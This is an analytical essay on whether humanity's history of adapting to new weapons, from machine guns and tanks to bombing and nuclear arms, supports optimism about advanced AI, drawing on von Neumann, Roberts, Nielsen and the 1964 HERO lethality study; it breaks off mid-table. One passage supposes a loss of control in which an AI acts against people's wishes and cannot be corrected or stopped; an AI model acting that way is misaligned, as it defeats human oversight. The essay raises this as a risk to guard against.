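# Does Humanity's Record of Adapting to New Weapons Justify Optimism About AI?

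## The argument from past military revolutions

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) are often told that humanity will probably come through it, as it came through machine guns, tanks, aircraft and nuclear bombs. Those weapons also arrived before armies and governments knew how to deal with them. The argument is older than modern AI. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) made it at the end of *Can We Survive Technology?*, a rather gloomy essay on nuclear weapons, automation and control of the climate. He asked whether people could adjust fast enough, and wrote that the most hopeful answer was that the species had faced similar trials before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them, "after varying amounts of trouble".

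Von Neumann, a pioneer of the computer and of game theory, was sitting on the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote the essay. Most of it explains why the hopeful answer might fail. He argued that from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, room to expand gave industrial society a safety factor. Machines got faster but human reaction times and habits did not, so people mostly used the extra speed to run larger operations in the same time. The tensions that technology created could spread over more territory and into bigger political units. This stops working once the operations are as large as the earth, and he thought they nearly were. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to stand alone militarily, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. Nuclear weapons, he argued, would soon make existing nations as unstable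 in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

If earlier generations survived partly because they had somewhere to retreat to and time to rearm, their survival is weak evidence about a world with nowhere to retreat. Von Neumann thought time was running short as well, because a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before anyone devised a countermeasure. In a separate article, "Defense in Atomic War", he added that even a defender who knew how to counter all fifty of an enemy's possible tricks would have to counter each one almost the instant it occurred. He thought bans on dangerous technologies were hopeless, and the only safeguard he could name was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". His view hardly supports complacency, but he also expected the crisis to grow until at least 1980, and no nuclear war came, so an optimist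 can fairly count those years as evidence that humanity adapts.

Seventy years later the historian Andrew Roberts made a version of the argument about soldiers. His essay "Challenge and Response in War" appeared in July 2025 in Yu, Roberts and Cagaptay's *Today's Soldier and the Current Military Revolution*, a collection from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Roberts listed weapons from slingshots, Greek fire and battle elephants through gunpowder and machine guns to tanks, fighter aircraft and nuclear bombs. Each gave its inventors a massive but temporary advantage, he argued, because opponents learned to copy or counter it. Cavalry facing riders with stirrups adopted them too, and armies used masks to protect against gas. Germany sent tanks into action in March 1918, eighteen months after the Allies had first used them on the Somme, and the Soviet Union tested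 its own atomic bomb less than four years after Nagasaki. P. W. Singer, who writes about military robots, had made much the same point earlier in Brookings' *Prepare for the Robot Wars*, saying that nobody keeps a first-mover advantage in war for good, as the Turks and Chinese found with gunpowder and the French with tanks.

Roberts meant this as a warning. High commands used to have time to respond, he wrote, but "Time will not be on the side of future armies", because the technologies now in development are so sophisticated. He gave no figures for how much faster change now happens, so the warning rests on his judgement. A bigger problem with using his list as a reason for calm is that a temporary advantage ends when another army catches up, which does not make people safer in general. When the Soviet Union tested its bomb, the American monopoly ended and two states could then destroy cities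 within hours.

The third version concerns political leaders. In 2013, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, posted *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* on LessWrong, an internet forum where people were discussing those dangers long before most governments were. The post presents an argument for hope, based on a sketch by Carl Shulman, without endorsing it. According to this argument, visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, and leaders who see them will probably take safety measures, as they did about asteroids. If they take those measures, all will be well.

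The researcher was "not very comforted", because leaders often fail despite plenty of warning, as with the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. The researcher also saw a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would come, and thought the measures would probably fall short anyway. *Elites and AI*, the same author's follow-up that June, answered the original question "probably not". The argument for hope is better than the weapons versions in one respect, since it includes a cause. Things go well because people notice a danger and act on it, so the argument fails if people take it as permission to ignore the danger.

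### The premises

None of these writers sets the whole inference out baldly. Written as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Several times in history, a new and much deadlier weapon found people unprepared.
2. Each time, people adapted and humanity survived.
3. Advanced AI is another case of the same kind.
4. What happened in all the earlier cases will probably happen in the next case of the same kind.
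5. Therefore humanity will probably adapt to advanced AI and survive it.

This argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true. Its strength depends partly on who chose the past cases and how. A list that includes only dangers people survived suffers from survivorship bias. The argument's strength also depends on whether AI belongs in the same reference class as tanks and bombs, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for a new one.

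The "and" in Premise 2 joins two very different claims. Humanity may have survived because people adapted, in which case it will survive the next case only if people adapt again, and soon enough. Or it may have survived because the weapon could never have killed everyone, however badly people handled it. In that case survival didn't depend on adaptation, and the record is no guide to whether humanity would survive a technology that could kill everyone.

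The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, accepts much of the argument but not its conclusion. He agrees with von Neumann that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems that science and technology created. If no artificial superintelligence were on the horizon, he would probably leave the worry to future generations. He defines superintelligence as a system that can quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual tasks far better than an intelligent person. He doubts that the past record carries over to such a system, especially if it speeds up the arrival of new problems. This is a doubt about premises 3 and 4, and it does not require disputing the history.

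### Adopting a weapon, using it well and being safe from it

Historians judge whether a new weapon amounts to a military revolution by its effects on tactics, organisation, doctrine and strategy, according to a writer for the defence website War on the Rocks. A military revolution, then, is a change in weapons and in how people use them that makes earlier ways of fighting ineffective.

*Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, covers eighteen advances in killing power, from the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb. It separates the invention of a working prototype from two later stages, adoption and assimilation. Armed forces adopt a weapon when they first buy and field it. They assimilate it when their tactics, organisation and doctrine (an army's official teaching on how to fight)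 make full use of it, and military leaders rather than inventors set the pace of this stage. Trevor Dupuy, the retired colonel who directed the organisation, thought assimilation much more important than adoption or invention, as the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) recounts.

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization judged whether an army had assimilated a weapon by signs that included confident, effective use and a drop in the army's own casualties. The other side's casualties were not a criterion. By the organisation's account, nobody fully assimilated the rifles, machine guns and quick-firing artillery of the previous decades until the Germans introduced the combat team in 1918. That was a real achievement, and it made German attacks more dangerous to the people facing them. When an army learns to use a weapon well,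 it solves its own problem but may leave everyone else in more danger.

The optimist's argument therefore needs a broader term than assimilation. Adaptation is any change in tactics, organisation, law or politics by which people use, counter or limit a new weapon. It can be military, such as digging a trench, or political, such as signing an arms treaty. The adaptation lag is the time between a weapon's adoption and adequate adaptation to it. Roberts's eighteen months for the German tanks is at most a military lag, and only for one side. The political lag matters more for a danger to humanity as a whole, and catching up with a rival does not shorten it. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, points out that societies often meet new threats with coordinated responses, which develop only as fast as institutions can act, even when the threats develop at the pace of technology.

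The 1964 study also found that every past assimilation of a new weapon required imaginative leaders, some coordination of national resources, and a chance to evaluate experience in combat. The last requirement is awkward for optimists, because it means that armies learned to handle new weapons by fighting with them. The study called for better peacetime testing as a substitute, and warned that fitting tactical nuclear weapons into a workable doctrine posed unprecedented difficulties. Learning from a first war is reasonable only if enough people and institutions survive it to learn.

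Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work and can act on its own for long periods. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets a higher bar for "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In late 2026 the best systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved open problems in mathematics, where Amodei saw only the beginnings of progress in January. Their abilities are still uneven, and they do not yet match experts across most intellectual work.

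### Who has to survive

"We survived" leaves open who "we" are. The army researchers of 1964 looked at soldiers on the side that used the weapon. Roberts thinks mainly about armies and alliances, and most fears a war with incalculable losses, nearly all of them on one side. Von Neumann worries about nations for most of his essay, but his hopeful sentence is about the species. The same event can count as a success or a disaster depending on whose survival is considered. Humanity survived the atomic bombs of 1945, which killed tens of thousands of people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Japan survived as a state, though it lost its empire and came under occupation.

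Humanity has survived every past military revolution, but few of them threatened its survival. Nielsen notes that in 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem without putting humanity at risk of extinction, but by 1960 they could plausibly threaten its existence. The stirrup, machine guns, tanks and the aircraft of the First World War therefore never tested whether the species could survive. Of everything on Roberts's list, only nuclear bombs and perhaps germ warfare look like tests of that kind. Counting by states or peoples instead of by species gives many more real tests, but that record includes the states and peoples that lost. An optimist who cites the many tests in this second count cannot also claim the perfect record, which comes from the first.

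Past wars also had human winners, so humanity survived even when one side adapted too slowly and lost. If people lose control of AI, meaning they can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes, there may be no human winner. Humanity as a whole could then lose as individual states did in the past, which would make the record of states more relevant than that of the species.

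### Three conclusions that people run together

Even if every premise is true, the numbered argument supports only the conclusion that humanity will probably survive advanced AI. It does not show that the harm along the way will be tolerable, or that preparing is unnecessary. People draw that last conclusion too, and it is the one that would change what governments and companies do. Von Neumann's "varying amounts of trouble" has to include two world wars, so a reader can accept his sentence and still expect something terrible.

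Showing that humanity will probably survive does not settle whether preparation is worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of survival is 95%. With about eight billion people alive, the remaining 5% risk amounts to an expected loss of 400 million lives. Preparation that cut the risk to 4% would save 80 million lives in expectation. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much it lowers the risk and what it costs.

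Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and he believes humanity has a way of gathering the strength it needs "seemingly at the last minute". He also thinks it would be absurd to shrug and see nothing to worry about. These views are consistent because his optimism is about what people will do. If humanity survived past dangers because people took them seriously, its survival is evidence that effort works. Anyone who concludes from the record that there is no need to prepare would have to show that things would have gone about as well without that effort.

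The best case for holding back comes from von Neumann himself. He wrote that experience shows nobody can predict how a technology will change politics and society, and that most first guesses are wrong, so one should not take the reforms currently on offer too seriously. Amodei reports something similar about Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, where lines that seemed important in advance turned out to be silly in retrospect. People who prepare early can easily prepare for the wrong thing. This is a good reason to prefer measures that can be revised, such as testing, and to be wary of rigid ones. It is a reason to do nothing only if waiting does little harm, which depends on how long the adaptation lag is and how much damage a technology can do in the meantime.

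## Case histories of the machine gun, the tank and the aircraft

Optimists cite the machine gun, the tank and the aircraft as problems that people solved. Historians know a good deal about how long armies took to adapt to each, and roughly how many people died in the meantime.

### What armies knew about machine guns before 1914

Richard Gatling built the first practical machine gun in 1862, and Hiram Maxim had an automatic one by 1884, so armies had decades to work out what such weapons would do in a European war. Senior British officers had mostly seen machine guns used in colonial campaigns, and tended to think those campaigns had little bearing on a war between Europeans. The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 was harder to dismiss, because two large modern armies fought each other with machine guns in front of observers from most of the countries that later fought in the First World War.

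Kenda (2005) reviewed the observers' reports in *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college. General Sir Ian Hamilton, the senior British officer observing from the Japanese side, described how an entrenchment with a single machine gun withstood five determined attacks. At the Battle of Mukden, the Japanese suffered so badly from Russian machine guns that they brought two mountain guns up to rifle range to destroy one of them. Near Port Arthur, a small Japanese party got through the barbed wire on 203-Metre Hill, but machine guns firing from the flank wiped it out.

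The British Army did very little with these reports. The chief instructor at its School of Musketry, N. R. McMahon, argued that one machine gun was worth forty rifles, even with a crew that had trained for only two weeks. In 1911 the General Staff turned down the school's request for light machine guns because it thought them tactically unnecessary, and according to Kenda, money was not a factor. That same year the army tightened its infantry formations to about one man per square yard. During exercises the infantry kept stopping to shoot instead of advancing, so senior officers looked for ways to make them advance faster.

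Some historians reject this picture of military ignorance. RealClearHistory's *Japan's Opening Volley* (2018) calls it laughable, since every great power sent observers to Manchuria and staff officers pored over the results. But officers can study a war closely and still take the wrong lesson. Japan had won by repeatedly sending infantry forward, and Brigadier Launcelot Kiggell of the British General Staff said in 1910 that the war had proved beyond doubt that the bayonet, or the fear of it, wins victories. *British Medical Casualties on the Western Front Part 2* (Payne, 2018) points out that Germany took a better lesson from the same war and stocked up on mortars for trench fighting. The British had no modern mortars in 1914 and improvised with catapults.

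There were also good reasons to doubt the machine gun. Early models were heavy and often jammed, and one Gatling used as much ammunition as a company of infantry. The US Army adopted a promising light gun in 1909, spent years trying to stop it from jamming, and entered the First World War without a reliable machine gun.

The French case is odder, because the French army had already adapted once. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, the army drew on that experience to write new regulations. These required large bodies of troops to spread out under effective fire, because they could not move or fight in close order. As memories of the war faded, younger officers who wanted revenge and admired Napoleon pushed the army back towards the attack, and by 1914 its doctrine was the offensive at all costs.

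### Bloch's forecast

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, predicted the next war better than most military professionals. He spent eight years studying the future of war and published six volumes on it, full of figures on rifle ranges, rates of fire and food supplies. He calculated that a hundred men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action while they crossed 300 yards. History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* quotes him as saying, "Everybody will be entrenched in the next war." Bloch expected terrible slaughter until commanders found that they could not force a decisive battle, then a stalemate while their countries ran out of food and money. He based this mainly on rifles and artillery, before he understood how destructive the machine gun would be. A panel of Russian military experts recommended his book to all staff officers and objected strongly only to his claim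 that the bayonet was obsolete.

His political forecast was much worse. Bloch thought war between great powers had become suicidal, so governments would stop waging it. Ferguson and Rogers (2026), in *School of War or School of Battle?*, argue that he assumed states act on rational calculation and forgot that they also fight out of honour and fear. He also believed no proud nation could bear the costs of modern war for more than a few months. Ferguson and Rogers think commanders who accepted his analysis would have been better prepared for the battles of 1914, but even less ready for the four-year war that followed.

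Bloch's mistake is relevant to anyone who expects people to deal with a danger once it becomes obvious. He had the military facts largely right, and they were in print fifteen years before the war. He assumed that governments would adapt to them, but the great powers went to war anyway, and four empires collapsed.

### Learning to attack

In the first four months of the war, 310,000 French soldiers died, almost twice as many as in the ten months of the Battle of Verdun. *War Losses* (Prost, 2014) attributes this to inexperience. The men had trained for infantry charges, did not know what heavy guns and machine guns could do, and ran towards them across open fields.

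Soldiers on both sides soon learned to defend themselves by digging, and by the end of 1914 two lines of trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea. This military adaptation took a few months and worked very well, but it left both sides with no good way to attack.

*No Man's Land, Part II* (2021) argues that machine guns were only part of the attacker's difficulty. According to *Military Developments of World War I* (2015), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, an attacker with enough shells and men could always take the first enemy trench and usually the second. By then the leading infantry was exhausted and its artillery was firing at the limit of its range. Fresh troops had to come up on foot, and horses had to drag the guns over ground torn up by the bombardment, while the defender brought in reserves by road and rail.

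On 1 July 1916 the British attacked on the Somme, after a week in which the Allies fired 1.5 million shells. By midnight the British had 57,470 casualties. The military history publisher Pen & Sword breaks this down into 19,240 dead, 35,493 wounded, 2,152 missing and 585 prisoners. The battle went on until November. The Independent reported for the centenary that the official British total of dead, wounded and missing was by then 419,654, for an advance of six miles.

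The French attacked beside the British on the first day and lost about 1,600 men. They used fewer divisions, and the Germans facing them were weaker and less ready, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, Philpott's *Beyond the 'Learning Curve'* takes the French success as proof that an army could win such a fight in 1916 if it had enough guns and controlled them properly. Philpott thinks the British had roughly the right ideas by then, but too few resources and too little practice for those ideas to be second nature.

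Artillery did most of the damage in trench warfare, although people usually remember the Somme as a massacre by machine gun. Storz's *Artillery* (2014) attributes 75% of known casualties in the trenches to it, though infantry fire hit more men when armies were on the move. Among wounded French soldiers, Prost attributes 60% of cases to shells and 34% to bullets, many of them fired from ordinary rifles. These figures depend on recorded wounds, so they are less reliable for men who died where they fell. Even so, a perfect defence against the machine gun in 1914 would have left soldiers exposed to the weapon that hurt most of them. Some defences against shellfire were simple but still took a long time to arrive. Payne notes that head, face and neck wounds doubled from 10% to 20% of the total once the armies went into trenches, yet the French, the first to issue a standard steel helmet, did so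 only in late 1915.

Officers also described better ways of attacking long before armies used them widely. In May 1915 a French captain, André Laffargue, proposed that small teams with light machine guns and grenades should go ahead of the main attack, slip into the German lines and silence the machine guns there. The French and British armies paid little attention at first. The Germans captured a copy of his pamphlet, then translated and printed it in the summer of 1916. By then, one of their own officers, Captain Wilhelm Rohr, had been training an assault unit in similar methods for about a year.

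In March 1917 the German army divided its ordinary infantry squads in two. Four men with a light machine gun fired to keep the enemy's heads down while the other seven moved. Units advanced in bounds, with one group firing while another ran forward. The leading troops went around strongpoints and left them for the men behind. Colonel Georg Bruchmüller replaced artillery bombardments lasting days or weeks with a few hours of very violent fire, which stunned the defenders and gave them less warning. The Germans tried the new infantry tactics on a large scale at Riga in September 1917 and issued them as official doctrine on 1 January 1918.

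The British relied more on machines. Payne says they went from a few hundred machine guns in 1914 to over 100,000 in 1918. By the end of the war they were also using radio to coordinate infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft, which 1914-1918-Online's *On the Road to Modern War* describes as the first modern combined-arms team.

### Biddle's modern system

The political scientist Stephen Biddle calls the way of fighting that emerged by 1918 the "modern system", and argues that armies have relied on it ever since. He thinks firepower was already so deadly by 1914 that large groups of soldiers could not survive moving in the open. Armies coped by exposing themselves less. Later inventions have mainly increased the distance at which exposed soldiers can be killed.

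Soldiers use cover, such as a ditch or a wall, to stop bullets and shell fragments, and concealment, such as woods or darkness, to keep the enemy from seeing where to aim. They disperse so that one shell or burst of fire hits only a few of them. While some soldiers fire to make the enemy take shelter, small groups move forward and choose their own route. In combined arms, each type of force makes up for another's weakness. For example, artillery can pin down a machine gun that would otherwise stop the infantry, and infantry can clear out the men who would otherwise ambush a tank. Commanders arrange defences in depth and keep reserves so that they can still stop an enemy who breaks through the front.

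On this account, armies adapted to machine guns by giving them less to hit, and never found a way to make the guns themselves harmless. The method works because the ground offers places to hide and a bullet that misses does no harm. It also needs well-trained soldiers and junior leaders who can make decisions alone, and armies used to rigid lines could not produce them quickly.

The modern system let armies keep functioning under fire, but attackers still took heavy losses. The Germans used their new tactics in the offensive that began on 21 March 1918, and by 4 April they had suffered 303,450 casualties, about a fifth of the troops available. 1914-1918-Online's *War Losses (Germany)* cites the historian John Keegan for the figure. The offensive gained a lot of ground but did not win the war.

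### The tank

Armies had much less warning of the tank. Britain developed it in secret to counter barbed wire and machine guns. The Germans had tested armed armoured cars before the war, but General Friedrich von Bernhardi wrote that the experiments had no serious military value. The British first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916, but they had only a few and the surprise soon wore off. French tanks went into action in April 1917 and did badly on poor ground.

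Erich Ludendorff, who by then largely directed the German war effort, concluded that tanks were a nuisance that the right tactics could deal with. German gunners trained to hit them, and the army built obstacles and introduced a heavy anti-tank rifle. Ludendorff underestimated what tanks could do in large numbers, as the British showed at Cambrai in November 1917, but these countermeasures were reasonable. The British had 414 tanks available when the Battle of Amiens began on 8 August 1918, 145 the next day and six on 12 August. Tanks broke down constantly, and the Germans had become better at knocking them out.

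Andrew Roberts cited the German tanks of March 1918 as evidence of how quickly an opponent catches up. But Germany fielded only fifteen of its own tanks and seventy-five captured ones, while Britain and France built more than 6,500. Germany adapted by learning to fight against tanks, but it remained far behind in using them.

Between the wars the Germans examined their failure. General Hans von Seeckt set up commissions to study the war, and one reported that the General Staff had too many tacticians and not enough people who understood weapons. The army had dismissed the tank but now became enthusiastic about it. Other countries modernised too. Britain's army had replaced its horses with motor vehicles by 1939, while the German army depended heavily on horses until 1945. How each side chose to use its tanks mattered most in 1940.

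In May 1940 the French and British had more tanks than the Germans, and on the whole better ones. 1914-1918-Online attributes the Allied defeat to scattering these tanks along the front in small groups, while the Germans concentrated theirs in Panzer divisions and sent them against decisive points. This explanation is a little too simple, because France had also formed mechanised and armoured divisions before the German attack. But France had not learned to use them well enough, and it asked for an armistice within six weeks of the attack.

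In the summer of 1940, a German officer could have cited the tank as a success of adaptation. Germany had gone from fifteen tanks of its own to the best armoured force in Europe in a little over twenty years. France, which had built more tanks than any other country in the previous war, faced four years of occupation. The Germans and their French collaborators deported about 75,000 Jews from the country, and only a few thousand returned. The same event was a successful adaptation for Germany and a defeat for France. The Allies eventually learned to beat Panzer divisions, so it is true that "humanity adapted to the tank", but that statement leaves out what happened to the people on the side that adapted more slowly.

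### From reconnaissance to burning cities

People foresaw the bombing of cities before aircraft could do much of it. In a 1908 novel by H. G. Wells, German airships devastate New York. In 1899 the first Hague peace conference had already banned dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft for five years. The second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not sign the renewal. This political adaptation came in good time but failed because too few powerful countries accepted it.

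Armies used aeroplanes only for reconnaissance at the start of the First World War. By the end, all sides had separate types for reconnaissance, bombing and fighting other aircraft. The two sides' combined losses on the Western Front rose from 37 aircraft in September 1915 to 832 in August 1918. Air forces grew faster than they learned to train people. Training deaths made up a quarter of German pilot losses, and closer to half of those in Britain's Royal Flying Corps. Because the enemy had no part in these deaths, they are some of the clearest examples of the harm caused by unreadiness.

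On 13 June 1917 German bombers killed 162 people in London in a single daylight raid. After the war the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that large fleets of bombers would decide future wars, and Britain and the United States built their air forces partly on his theory. By 1945 air forces had learned to send hundreds of bombers over one city and start fires that merged and spread. The raids on Dresden that February killed up to 25,000 people, according to a commission of historians that reported in 2010. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March, though estimates vary.

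By the narrow military standard this was adaptation, because the air forces had learned to use their weapon to full effect, but it made things far worse for the people being bombed. Biddle's methods could not help them much, because a city cannot hide or spread out as soldiers can. Its people can only leave or go into shelters, and the government needs to have organised both beforehand. Good air defences saved many lives in some places, but Tokyo's were nowhere near good enough.

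Changing the law took even longer. Airmen first dropped bombs from aeroplanes in 1911, but governments did not agree a treaty that clearly prohibited treating a whole city as one military target until 1977. The United States still has not ratified it. On this measure, the political adaptation lag was at least 66 years. Humanity survived conventional bombing because the bombs could never have killed everyone, not because people had adapted to them.

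### How many deaths the delay caused

*Military Developments of World War I* says that "hundreds of thousands" of soldiers died because generals were learning to use their weapons by trial and error, but it gives no calculation. Prost estimates that about 10 million soldiers died in the war, so even 900,000 deaths from this cause would be 9% of the total.

Prost's figures allow a rough check for France. The country and its colonies lost about 1.4 million soldiers, 310,000 of them in the first four months. That is 77,500 a month, against about 23,000 a month for the rest of the war. If soldiers had died at the lower rate from the beginning, France would have lost about 220,000 fewer men, or 16% of its total.

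This calculation is not a proper measurement of the lag. Armies moving in the open lose more men than armies in trenches, however good their tactics, so some of those 220,000 would have died anyway. On the other hand, the lower rate includes many later deaths in badly planned attacks. The calculation does suggest that unreadiness caused a very large number of deaths, though a minority of the total.

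Most of the rest died because governments could put millions of men into the field and keep them there for years. France alone mobilised 8 million. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 killed 184,000 people, by the historian Mark Mazower's count, but lasted less than a year. The First World War killed soldiers at an average rate of almost 200,000 a month for more than four years. If it had ended a year earlier, and the average had held, over two million of them would have lived, far more than the "hundreds of thousands" who died while armies learned to fight. Governments could have made peace earlier without any tactical discovery by settling for less than they wanted, but they kept fighting because each side still hoped to win.

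These causes overlap, since the war lasted so long partly because neither side knew how to break through. Some of the deaths in 1916 and 1917 were therefore due to the military lag as well as to politics. But faster learning might not have saved lives overall. If Germany alone had learned how to break through in 1915, France might have fallen then instead of in 1940. If both sides had learned, they might have fought more mobile battles with the same millions of men.

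Many historians also deny that the armies were slow to adapt. Defence-in-Depth's *Lions Led by Donkeys* (2014) names ten who have shown that the German, French or British army learned during the war. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of her work, the historian Aimée Fox describes systematic efforts to adapt in the British Army, which had the advantage of starting without a rigid doctrine. Terraine, in *British Military Leadership in the First World War*, remarks that the British generals derided as donkeys stopped the most powerful offensive of the war in April 1918 and went on to win. Philpott thinks the phrase "learning curve" makes the process sound too smooth, because armies had setbacks and their enemies were learning too. He argues that by 1918 the British Army was doing something entirely different from what it had done in 1914.

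The defenders have a strong case about the war years, since no army found a quick solution and all changed greatly. Their case is weaker for the years before 1914, when the British General Staff refused light machine guns that its own experts wanted. Even during the war, some of the delay looks avoidable. Laffargue's ideas were available in 1915, and *Military Developments of World War I* blames Field Marshal Haig's prejudices for holding back several British artillery officers who had worked out better methods.

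If the historians are right, many of these commanders were capable people with every reason to learn quickly and fresh evidence from the front every day, yet they took more than three years to work out how to attack a trench. That is less encouraging than if the generals had been incompetent, because then cleverer people could expect to do much better next time.

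## Measurements of casualties and adaptation time

The machine gun, the tank and the aircraft are too few cases to show how long armies usually take to adapt. In 1964 the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) looked for a general pattern in its list of eighteen advances in killing power. It counted only weapons that changed the nature of warfare, so it included Hiram Maxim's machine gun but not the better machine guns that followed. Four of the eighteen relied on muscle: the long Macedonian pike, the Roman short sword, the English longbow and the Mongol bow. Four more came from the early centuries of gunpowder, ending with the flintlock musket and its bayonet. The other ten date from the 1840s to 1945.

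HERO's contributors wrote some 58 papers in a few months, and the staff charted when armies had adopted and assimilated each weapon. They chose the advances by judging what each weapon could do, because casualties were a poor guide. Enemy action killed about 21 of every 1,000 Union soldiers a year in the American Civil War, compared with 12 of every 1,000 American soldiers in the First World War and 9 in the Second. The artillery of 1944 was deadlier than a Civil War musket, so something other than the weapons must have lowered the death rate.

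### How long assimilation took

In its summary, HERO put the time from a weapon's invention to its adoption at 15 to 20 years and said assimilation took roughly another 20. The first figure is doubtful because the body of the study gives the same 15 to 20 years as the time from the end of a major war to the appearance of the next group of new weapons. It would therefore be a mistake to add the two figures and conclude that a weapon takes 40 years to get from prototype to full use.

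HERO blamed the delays before adoption on money and habit. After a major war, armies have small budgets and large stocks of old weapons to use up. New ideas also get little attention until the officers who made their careers with those weapons retire. And armies have few chances to find out that they are wrong. A French officer who joined in 1872 at 21 would have been 63 before he faced a European enemy.

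HERO found that the 20-year delay between adoption and assimilation had barely changed in a century, even though new weapons were arriving faster and faster. Twenty years is about one generation. If the delay depends on how long it takes to replace the people in charge, faster invention won't shorten it. That would weaken the case for relying on adaptation to AI, since developers release much stronger systems every few months.

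HERO's own dates suggest that even 20 years is optimistic. Britain first used tanks in 1916, and HERO thought that Germany had assimilated them by the campaigns of 1939 and 1940, which is fairly close to 20 years. But HERO dated the assimilation of both the long-range rifle of the 1850s and Maxim's machine gun of the 1880s to 1918. It did say that assimilation takes longer when the right conditions are missing, but it was referring mainly to the centuries before 1830. Twenty years seems closer to what a well-organised army can manage than to an average.

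A paper in HERO's supporting volume, based on work by the historian Theodore Ropp, adds a fourth condition, the ability to analyse evidence soundly, to leadership, coordination and experience in battle. HERO argued that Prussia and later Germany led in military affairs for about a century because their general staff organised leadership and coordination systematically instead of relying on a genius to appear. This also let them learn quickly from battles, including those fought by other countries, though the learning still depended on someone having fought them.

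HERO found no good substitute for battle. It judged that war games and computer evaluations were not realistic enough, and that field exercises lacked the danger and destruction of combat. It had some hope for a scheme in which soldiers would operate tanks and aircraft by remote control, so they could fight real battles with live weapons without anyone getting hurt. HERO expected a working prototype within two years.

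Some adaptation comes well before the 20 years are up. Ropp noticed that small units learned to protect themselves from machine guns and quick-firing artillery long before armies learned to attack with them. The trenches of 1914 fit this pattern. If the pattern is general, the first adaptation to a new weapon is often defensive and comes this early, but only when ordinary soldiers can improvise a defence with what they have, such as a spade.

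HERO also addressed the optimist's argument, which people were already applying to nuclear weapons. They pointed out that a medieval pope had condemned the crossbow as inhuman, that writers in the early twentieth century had thought machine guns and high explosives made war impossible, and that human ingenuity had coped each time. HERO, which had studied the record of new weapons more systematically than anyone before it, accepted the history but found "nothing in history to assure us that there is an immutable law" about weapons. Its eighteen advances included several sharp breaks, which differed from one another, and the atomic bomb was a much bigger break than any before it. A historian might feel that people would somehow learn to control the bomb, but could not prove it from the record.

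### The lethality index

To compare a sword with a howitzer, HERO's director, Trevor Dupuy, worked out a score that he called a theoretical lethality index. For most weapons it is the product of six numbers:

L = F × N × E × (1 + √(R/1000)) × A × S

F is the number of times the weapon can strike in an hour under ideal conditions. N is the number of people one strike can hit in a crowd where each person has four square feet. E is the chance that a hit puts someone out of action. R is the effective range in yards, and because of the square root, doubling the range multiplies the score by much less than two. A is the chance that a well-aimed strike hits its target, and S is the weapon's reliability, which accounts for misfires and duds.

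Take a machine gun of the First World War. In theory it could fire 24,000 rounds an hour, but Dupuy cut this by a third because the gun overheats, so F is 16,000. Each bullet hits one person, and E is 0.8. The range is 600 yards, which gives a range factor of 1 + √0.6, or 1.775. With 0.7 for accuracy and 0.8 for reliability, the calculation is:

16,000 × 1 × 0.8 × 1.775 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 12,700

For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the scores of all the weapons on board and multiplied the total by the square root of the vehicle's speed in miles per hour. He then added a bonus for its ability to survive being hit.

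A sword or pike scores 20 on this index, a longbow 34 and an eighteenth-century flintlock musket 47. The arquebus, the first reliable handgun, scores only 10, less than the bows it eventually replaced. A French 75 mm field gun scores 340,000 and a Second World War medium tank about 2.2 million. An atomic bomb with the force of 20,000 tons of TNT scores nearly 49 million, even though Dupuy counted only its blast, not its heat or radiation.

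Many of these inputs are guesses. Dupuy admitted that he had chosen the constant in the range factor "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively", and his 0.8 for a javelin's accuracy had no firmer basis. The assumption of a packed crowd matters more. It makes an exploding shell look enormously deadly by placing hundreds of people where it lands, although soldiers who know about shells do not stand so close together.

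On Dupuy's index, the machine gun is about 270 times as lethal as the flintlock, but he estimated that it caused only a little over five times as many casualties in battle. By his estimates, each flintlock of the Napoleonic Wars caused about 0.14 casualties a day, and each machine gun of 1918 about 0.77. The machine gun of the Second World War scores higher on the index than the 1918 gun but caused fewer casualties, about 0.48 a day. The machine-gun figures are very rough, since they come from a few days of heavy fighting by one American army, and Dupuy assumed that rifles and machine guns had caused equal shares of the bullet wounds. But even if they are wrong by a factor of several, casualties per weapon still rose far less than the index did.

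### How soldiers spread out

Dispersion explains much of that gap. Dupuy compared the areas occupied by typical forces of 100,000 men in four wars. He took the areas for the two world wars from an article by William Stewart, an army officer. The table converts the areas into square metres per man. The fourth column divides each force's area, in square miles, by the combined lethality index of all its weapons, in millions. A low number means soldiers stood too close together for the firepower of their time.

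| War | Area per man (m²) | Index of the whole force (millions) | Area divided by index | Hours for reserves to cross the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 208 | 5.5 | 1.46 | 3.0 |
| American Civil War | 267 | 14.3 | 0.72 | 3.3 |
| First World War | 3,630 | 232.8 | 0.60 | 8.5 |
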